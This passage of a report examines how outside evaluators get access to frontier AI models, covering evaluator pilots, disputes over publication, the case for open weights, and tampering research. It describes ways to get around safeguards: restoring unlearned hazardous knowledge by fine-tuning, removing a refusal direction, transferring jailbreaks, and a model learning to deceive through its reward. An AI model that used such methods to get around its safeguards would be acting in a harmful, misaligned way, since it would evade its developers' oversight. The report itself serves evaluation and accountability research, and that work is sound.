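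METR told readers that OpenAI had to approve its review and that this had not changed METR's conclusions. But OpenAI had METR remove a passage comparing the published paper on the experiments with an earlier draft that OpenAI considered confidential. The passage concerned METR's request for clear criteria for deciding when a model has reached a dangerous level of ability. METR thought this was the only one of its six most urgent recommendations that OpenAI had not fully carried out. OpenAI replied that it had internal thresholds, but it didn't share them. Readers could still learn about the disagreement, but without some of the evidence.

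In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control," and days later OpenAI said they should have "editorial independence." But on 13 October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that both companies had "sought significant control over what outside evaluators can publish." It cited two people familiar with the discussions.

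According to these people, the companies worried that the findings could reveal trade secrets and that embedded evaluators might take proprietary information to rivals. One source said the measures under discussion included having lab employees observe the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. The bar on working at two labs is a normal precaution, but having employees observe evaluators could do more damage, because other employees are unlikely to speak frankly to an evaluator while a colleague is watching.

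Trade secrets are a difficult problem because they may also be evidence of risk. For example, the way a company rewarded a model during training could be valuable to a competitor and also be the best explanation of why the model learned to deceive. Another person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that this overlap can lead to arguments and redactions.

Both companies disputed parts of this account, according to *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026). Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before chose their own methods and decided what to publish, but that it keeps the right to review and approve reports by new firms while they learn how its models work. OpenAI said it didn't want to approve whole reports. It said that it usually removes secret details and that evaluators can disclose when it has made large cuts.

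Anthropic concedes in its reply that it can block some reports, and new firms are probably the least able to bargain over this. OpenAI's reply is a real change from the contracts it published a year earlier, which required its written approval. The sources said both companies still wanted strict control on 5 October, but one source thought Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed by 8 October.

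### The rules inside OpenAI

The agreements OpenAI announced in November are more generous than its old contracts. Transluce has editorial control of its report. OpenAI sees it first and may request redactions of intellectual property and other nonpublic information, but Transluce can say publicly if these restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions. Transluce will also list the additional access it requested and whether OpenAI agreed.

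Transluce is not allowed to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is a serious restriction, because the risks of internal use were one of the main reasons for putting evaluators inside the labs.

The unredacted findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also take disagreements over access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and the committee. Transluce describes the committee as independent, but it belongs to the foundation that controls OpenAI. The agreement doesn't mention an outside arbitrator.

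Apollo will publish two reports, one on training and the other on its remaining three questions. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but may not ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

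Apollo Research calls its freedom to explain the conditions and limits of its work "meta-transparency" and considers it essential to the pilot. This right is useful, particularly given the later dispute over scope, but it only lets readers know that something is missing, not whether OpenAI has removed a harmless technical detail or the most worrying evidence in the report.

OpenAI also has rules on conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and responsible disclosure. Cooling-off periods usually restrict what work people can take on for a while after seeing sensitive material. Responsible disclosure gives a company time to fix a problem before the public hears about it. That delay makes sense for a flaw that criminals could exploit, but less sense for a finding that the company's own tests are poor.

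### Who chooses and pays

On 18 September 2026, Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Accenture's AI arm, Faculty, will attack Anthropic's newest models, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. Anthropic will pay for the work directly. In the same announcement, it said that the money should come from a shared fund or from government, but that neither source exists yet.

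Accenture is also a major Anthropic customer. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Accenture has the largest deployment of Claude Code, and that the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years. So a report that Claude was unsafe would be awkward for Accenture as well as for Anthropic.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. This arrangement may not meet that standard. Accenture is so large that it could probably lose Anthropic's fees without much trouble, while a small nonprofit might not be able to. Accenture's heavy use of Claude Code is harder to reconcile with the rule against operational dependence.

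The update also announced that Anthropic had started giving a METR team "employee-like access" and that METR would publish its risk assessments. As described, this arrangement is much closer to the September pledges than OpenAI's agreement with Transluce is. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and has held early discussions with other organizations, including Hugging Face.

Evaluators can avoid some of these conflicts by refusing payment. Transluce is taking none for its OpenAI pilot, although OpenAI provides the computing power, devices and workspace. But OpenAI must approve each Transluce employee who takes part, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Most auditors don't have clients who want to buy them, but Mowshowitz cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly turned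 OpenAI down, which suggests that it values its independence.

Payment is only part of the problem, because even an unpaid evaluator needs the company to choose it. Longpre and colleagues cited research on the conflicts of interest that arise when companies select their own auditors. They also quoted a 2023 statement by the Ada Lovelace Institute and other civil society groups that companies must not "assign and mark their own homework." Independence wouldn't guarantee a good assessment, however. Huo (2026) points out in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that there are also doubts about the state of the science.

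### The firings at OpenAI

Embedded evaluators need employees who will talk to them. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, according to the Associated Press (*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, October 2026).

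The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the company had objected to the manner of communicating with METR, and that talking to METR was the job. The researchers wrote in a letter that they feared OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI maintains that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out."

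In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, an opinion article in Fortune, Koch (2026) argues that the firings show the danger of letting them do so. Koch helps whistleblowers at AI companies and so has a side in this dispute. The public evidence doesn't settle who is right, and a company can reasonably fire people who mishandle confidential information. But the firings could make evaluators' work harder either way, because an employee who isn't sure what OpenAI objected to has good reason to say as little as possible to outsiders.

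### Standards, deadlines and bills

Evaluators can reduce the companies' control by agreeing on common terms. The AI Evaluator Forum has published AEF-1, a standard for the minimum conditions under which outside evaluators should work. Transluce will use it to document the conditions of its OpenAI pilot. If other evaluators do the same, readers can compare assessments and see which company granted the least. But a company can still turn away evaluators who insist on the standard.

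The US government has asked for outside scrutiny but has not so far required it. Companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments signed on 29 September 2026. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. The companies will still do the hiring, and the deadline may not change much at OpenAI, because it presents its embedded assessments as fulfilling its commitments under the accord, which Mowshowitz finds plausible.

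Congress could take the choice away from the companies. The news site Transformer, in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), describes three major proposals, none of them law as of 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is weaker in that it sets no binding federal safety standards.

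The SAFE AI Act would do the most about access, because it would place government evaluators inside AI companies that neither picked nor paid them. But the bill is a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Government evaluators also wouldn't help a university researcher who loses an account for testing a jailbreak. That researcher would still need a safe harbor or a model that no company can switch off.

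## The case that only open weights allow full study

Researchers can download an open-weight model and study it without project approval or an account that its developer could suspend. They can inspect and alter the model as they like, and run the same test on the same file ten years later. The developer of a closed model decides who can use it, what they can inspect or change, and how long it stays available.

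Studying open weights requires hardware. A hypothetical model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes. A university using chips with 80 gigabytes of memory would need at least 13 of them to load the model, and many more to train it further.

Connor Leahy, who co-founded EleutherAI, a group that publishes open models, made an early case for release. He wrote that important safety research "can only be done with access to large, pretrained models" (quoted in Bucknall and Trager, 2023, *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*). This is an argument for access, and it supports publishing the weights only if companies can't or won't provide that access themselves.

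Many critics of the current programs think companies can give researchers deeper access without releasing model weights. Bucknall and Trager want them to build special research interfaces. Casper, Ezell and colleagues want outsiders to examine the internals of closed models without taking a copy away (*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, 2024), as do Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, 2026). Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (*Frontier AI Auditing*, 2026) call for rigorous outside assessment of the leading companies. That paper's co-authors include people from Apollo Research, METR and Transluce. All of this work helps the case for open weights by showing what researchers lose without deeper access, but it does not recommend publishing the strongest models.

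### Projects that researchers dropped

Bucknall and Trager interviewed 12 AI researchers. Seven, all based mainly at universities, said they often chose projects based on the access they had. One said their lab might have done "entire projects" with better access. Another wanted to study how models change under fine-tuning (training a finished model further on new examples) but couldn't without a practical way to fine-tune one.

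Eight interviewees said companies disclosed too little about their models. Missing information can lead researchers to a wrong explanation even when the experiment works. In one published example, a researcher explained a model's behavior by assuming that its developer had trained it on human feedback. After publication, several credible sources told the researcher that the assumption was wrong, so the explanation no longer held.

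The authors also reviewed 66 AI safety papers published between 2020 and April 2023. Of the 44 on alignment or interpretability, 25 used models built by the researchers or their employers, 17 used open models and two used a mixture. None relied on an API alone. Among the 18 papers by academics, ten used open models and five used an API. The sample leans toward company research because the authors started with papers from five AI organizations and then added papers that cited them. Even so, it shows that people who needed to see inside a model or retrain it rarely used a commercial interface.

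These findings don't all favor open weights. Some researchers dropped projects because the open models of the time weren't good enough. One was studying how a model keeps track of what a name such as *x* stands for after a user defines it. GPT-4 did this easily but the large open models struggled, so there was little point in looking inside them for the mechanism. Current open models are far better, but the same problem will come up whenever an ability appears first in a closed model.

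Anthropic's training program relies heavily on open models. More than 200 people have taken part in its fellowship since early 2025, and Anthropic gives each about $15,000 a month for computing. That is $60,000 over four months, or sixty times its usual grant to outside safety researchers. But according to Anthropic's job listing, fellows "primarily use external infrastructure (e.g. open-source models, public APIs)." So even people whom Anthropic selects, pays and mentors do most of their work without access to Claude's internals. They have still produced useful research, including a published tool that traces some of the steps a model takes to reach an answer. Other researchers can use it on supported models to change a feature inside the model and see how the output changes.

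### What prompts alone can miss

Casper and colleagues give several reasons why black-box tests fall short. A model accepts far more prompts than anyone could try, so testers have to guess which ones matter, and their guesses shape the results. If a company knows the test questions, it can train the model to answer those well without fixing the underlying problem. When testers ask a model to explain an answer, the explanation often doesn't match how the model produced it.

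With the weights, a tester can calculate which changes to a prompt would make a harmful answer more likely, which is usually much faster than trial and error. A tester can also look for information that the model contains but hasn't used. Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor checking whether a model tailors its answers to a user's politics. With prompts alone, the auditor can collect many conversations in which it doesn't, but the next one might be different. Showing that the model's internal activity contains no trace of whether the user is liberal or conservative would be much stronger evidence, because the model can't tailor its answers to information it doesn't represent.

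Black-box tests do have advantages. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the same test works on models of any design and that the results reflect how the system would behave in practice. It treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit but does not settle when an auditor needs more.

The best measurement of the difference comes from Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. They took Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, and used eight "unlearning" methods to try to remove knowledge of biology that could help someone build a weapon. They saved eight versions of the model from each method and added one that other researchers had published, for a total of 65.

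They then tried to get the knowledge back with 11 attacks. Five used only prompts. The other six altered the model, either by changing its internal activity as it ran or by changing its weights, for example through fine-tuning. The measure was the model's score on a multiple-choice biology test, where guessing gets about 25%. The original model scored 70%. These are the results for the best version from three of the methods:

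| Unlearning method | Score after unlearning | After the best prompt attack | After the best attack on the model itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| Erasure of language memory | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Tamper attack resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% |

Representation rerouting left nearly all the knowledge in the model, but a tester who had only prompts would have concluded that it had worked almost perfectly. The method in the bottom row held up better, but it left the model barely able to write fluently.

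On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two kinds of fine-tuning did at least as well as the best prompt attack. The UK AI Security Institute also tried a prompt attack that it had kept secret from most of the team, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 models. For six of the eight unlearning methods, a single training step raised the score by more than 25 percentage points. One step is far too little to teach a model that much biology, so the unlearning must have hidden the knowledge without removing it.

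This is strong evidence that testing a model only with prompts can badly underestimate what it knows. But all 65 models were made from the same small model, and larger models may behave differently. The experiment also doesn't show that a tester needs a copy of the weights, because a company can offer fine-tuning through an API. Che and colleagues cite earlier work in which ten training examples were enough to break the safeguards of GPT-3.5, a closed model. Their results also strengthen the case against publishing weights, because they show that unlearning, like refusal training, is easy to undo.

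### How much access is "appropriate"

Companies can sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to help show that they comply with the EU's AI law. Under the code, they should give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but the code doesn't specify what that means in practice. It names three standards a company might meet: best practice, the state of the art, and something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues propose an access level for each.

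| Level | Access to the model | Information about it | Time | Standard in the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompts to checkpoints and helpful-only versions, with chains of thought visible and filters on or off | Instructions the company gives the model, subjects covered in training, details of safeguards | At least 20 business days | Best practice |
| 2 | Also fine-tuning, output probabilities and the filters' responses | Also a detailed account of the company's own test methods | At least 20 business days | State of the art |
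| 3 | Also reading and changing internal activity, and testing the filters directly | Also a breakdown of the training data, full internal test reports and transcripts | More than 20 business days | More innovative |

This is the authors' interpretation of the code, and they acknowledge that others may read it differently. They think the companies could offer level 2 now without much security risk.

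By this measure, much of the pre-release testing doesn't reach level 1. Apollo Research and the UK institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported giving testers at most two to three weeks, which is only 10 to 15 business days, and Google DeepMind's testers had no helpful-only model.

In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues wrote that white-box access "has not been piloted by external evaluators on closed source models." The pilots announced that autumn changed this only slightly. Apollo's four months and Transluce's six weeks at OpenAI are both longer than 20 business days, and the training data, internal tests and monitoring records on offer resemble the information in level 3. But only Goodfire is assigned to analyze a model's internals, and it works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. METR's "employee-like access" at Anthropic could go as deep,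 depending on which employees' access it resembles.

### What open weights leave out

The most obvious problem with studying open models is that people worry most about the closed ones. *TamperBench* (2026), a toolkit for testing whether safeguards survive tampering, puts the best open models only several months behind the closed ones. This lag hardly matters for many scientific questions, but it matters a lot for dangerous abilities, because outsiders know least about a new ability while only closed models have it.

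Some findings from open models carry over to closed ones. Casper and colleagues note that researchers found several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by developing them on open models and then trying them on the closed ones. Attacks can transfer this way because anyone with an account can check whether they succeed. Reassuring results are harder to transfer. If a researcher finds that an open model has no hidden ability, that is very weak evidence about Claude, which has different training and weights.

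Weights also leave out much of what an auditor needs to know about a developer. They don't come with the training data or a record of how the company rewarded the model, what its own tests found and how its staff used the model before release. Casper and colleagues call access to such information "outside-the-box" access. It can let auditors trace a fault to its source, such as harmful material in a dataset. Companies can keep all of this secret even when they publish a model's weights, or show it to auditors without publishing them.

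### Studying internals without a copy

A company could let researchers run their own analyses on its computers and send them the results, preventing them only from copying the model's weights. Casper and colleagues list the main techniques for testing a model from the inside and find that this arrangement could support all of them.

Such an interface is difficult to build because a researcher with enough of the right results could reconstruct parts of the model, so the company would have to refuse certain requests. Casper and colleagues suggest a process for settling disputes over these refusals. Another option is to give researchers a mock version of the model to develop their tests on, and then run the finished tests on the real one. Companies can also let researchers work in a secure room on company premises. The International Atomic Energy Agency already inspects nuclear facilities on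 site, with more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries.

Potential users of a research interface disagree about how well it would work. One of Bucknall and Trager's interviewees said interpretability researchers currently "need everything," including full access to the code. Another thought they could map parts of a model without seeing the exact numbers. A third doubted that this could work without revealing a lot about the model's design. Charnock and colleagues add that some of the privacy tools are still too slow and cumbersome for routine use on large models.

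If companies solve these problems, open weights will no longer offer a deeper view of a model than structured access. Open weights will still be the only form of access that a company can't narrow or withdraw. This is an advantage given the suspensions and disputes over scope, but it doesn't mean that only open weights allow full study.

### Five questions and the access they need

This table shows the differences through particular questions. In it, "deep structured access" means that a company lets outsiders fine-tune a closed model and read and change its internal activity, but keeps the weights.

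| Question | Ordinary API | Deep structured access | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where does a refusal come from? | Rarely answers it | Answers it if the filters are included | Answer it for the model, but not for a company's filters |
| Is the model hiding an ability? | Sometimes answers it | Gives good evidence | Give good evidence, for that model only |
| What does a feature inside it represent? | Can't answer it | Can answer it | Can answer it |
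| How do people use it? | Can't answer it | Can't answer it without usage data | Can't answer it |
| Does an old result replicate? | Only while the model is on sale | Only while the company keeps that version available | Can answer it at any time |

When Claude or ChatGPT refuses a request, the cause may be the model's training, its instructions or a separate filter. An ordinary user sees much the same refusal in each case. A tester who can switch off the filters can check whether the model still refuses. If it does, the cause is in its instructions or its training, and the tester can look for it in the model's internal activity. Andy Arditi and others report, in a paper cited by Che and colleagues, that a single direction in that activity controls refusal. Researchers can test this on any open model by removing the direction and seeing whether the model stops refusing, but the test won't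 show them what Anthropic's filters block.

A tester can check whether a model is hiding an ability by fine-tuning it on a few examples of the task and seeing whether its score jumps, as it did in the biology experiment. A jump after so little training suggests that the model already had the ability. If the score doesn't move, the result is less clear, because a different attack might have raised it.

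A feature is a pattern of internal activity that seems to stand for something, such as a city or a lie. Researchers look at which texts activate it, then strengthen or suppress it and check whether the output changes as expected. Someone who sees only the output can't do either step, but both work equally well on a downloaded model or through a good research interface.

Publishing the weights may make it harder to learn how people use a model, because no single organization has the records when people run it on their own computers. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) argues that independent researchers need better access to data on how AI is used, because the companies best placed to see the risks have financial and reputational reasons to play them down.

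Open weights have the clearest advantage in replication. A researcher can keep the file, check that it hasn't changed, and run the old test with the original settings. With a closed model, the company may have updated or retired the version used in the original study, and then nobody outside can tell whether a different result means the first one was wrong or the model has changed. Bucknall and Trager recommended that companies keep old versions available to researchers after newer ones come out. That would solve most of the problem for as long as the companies continued to do it.
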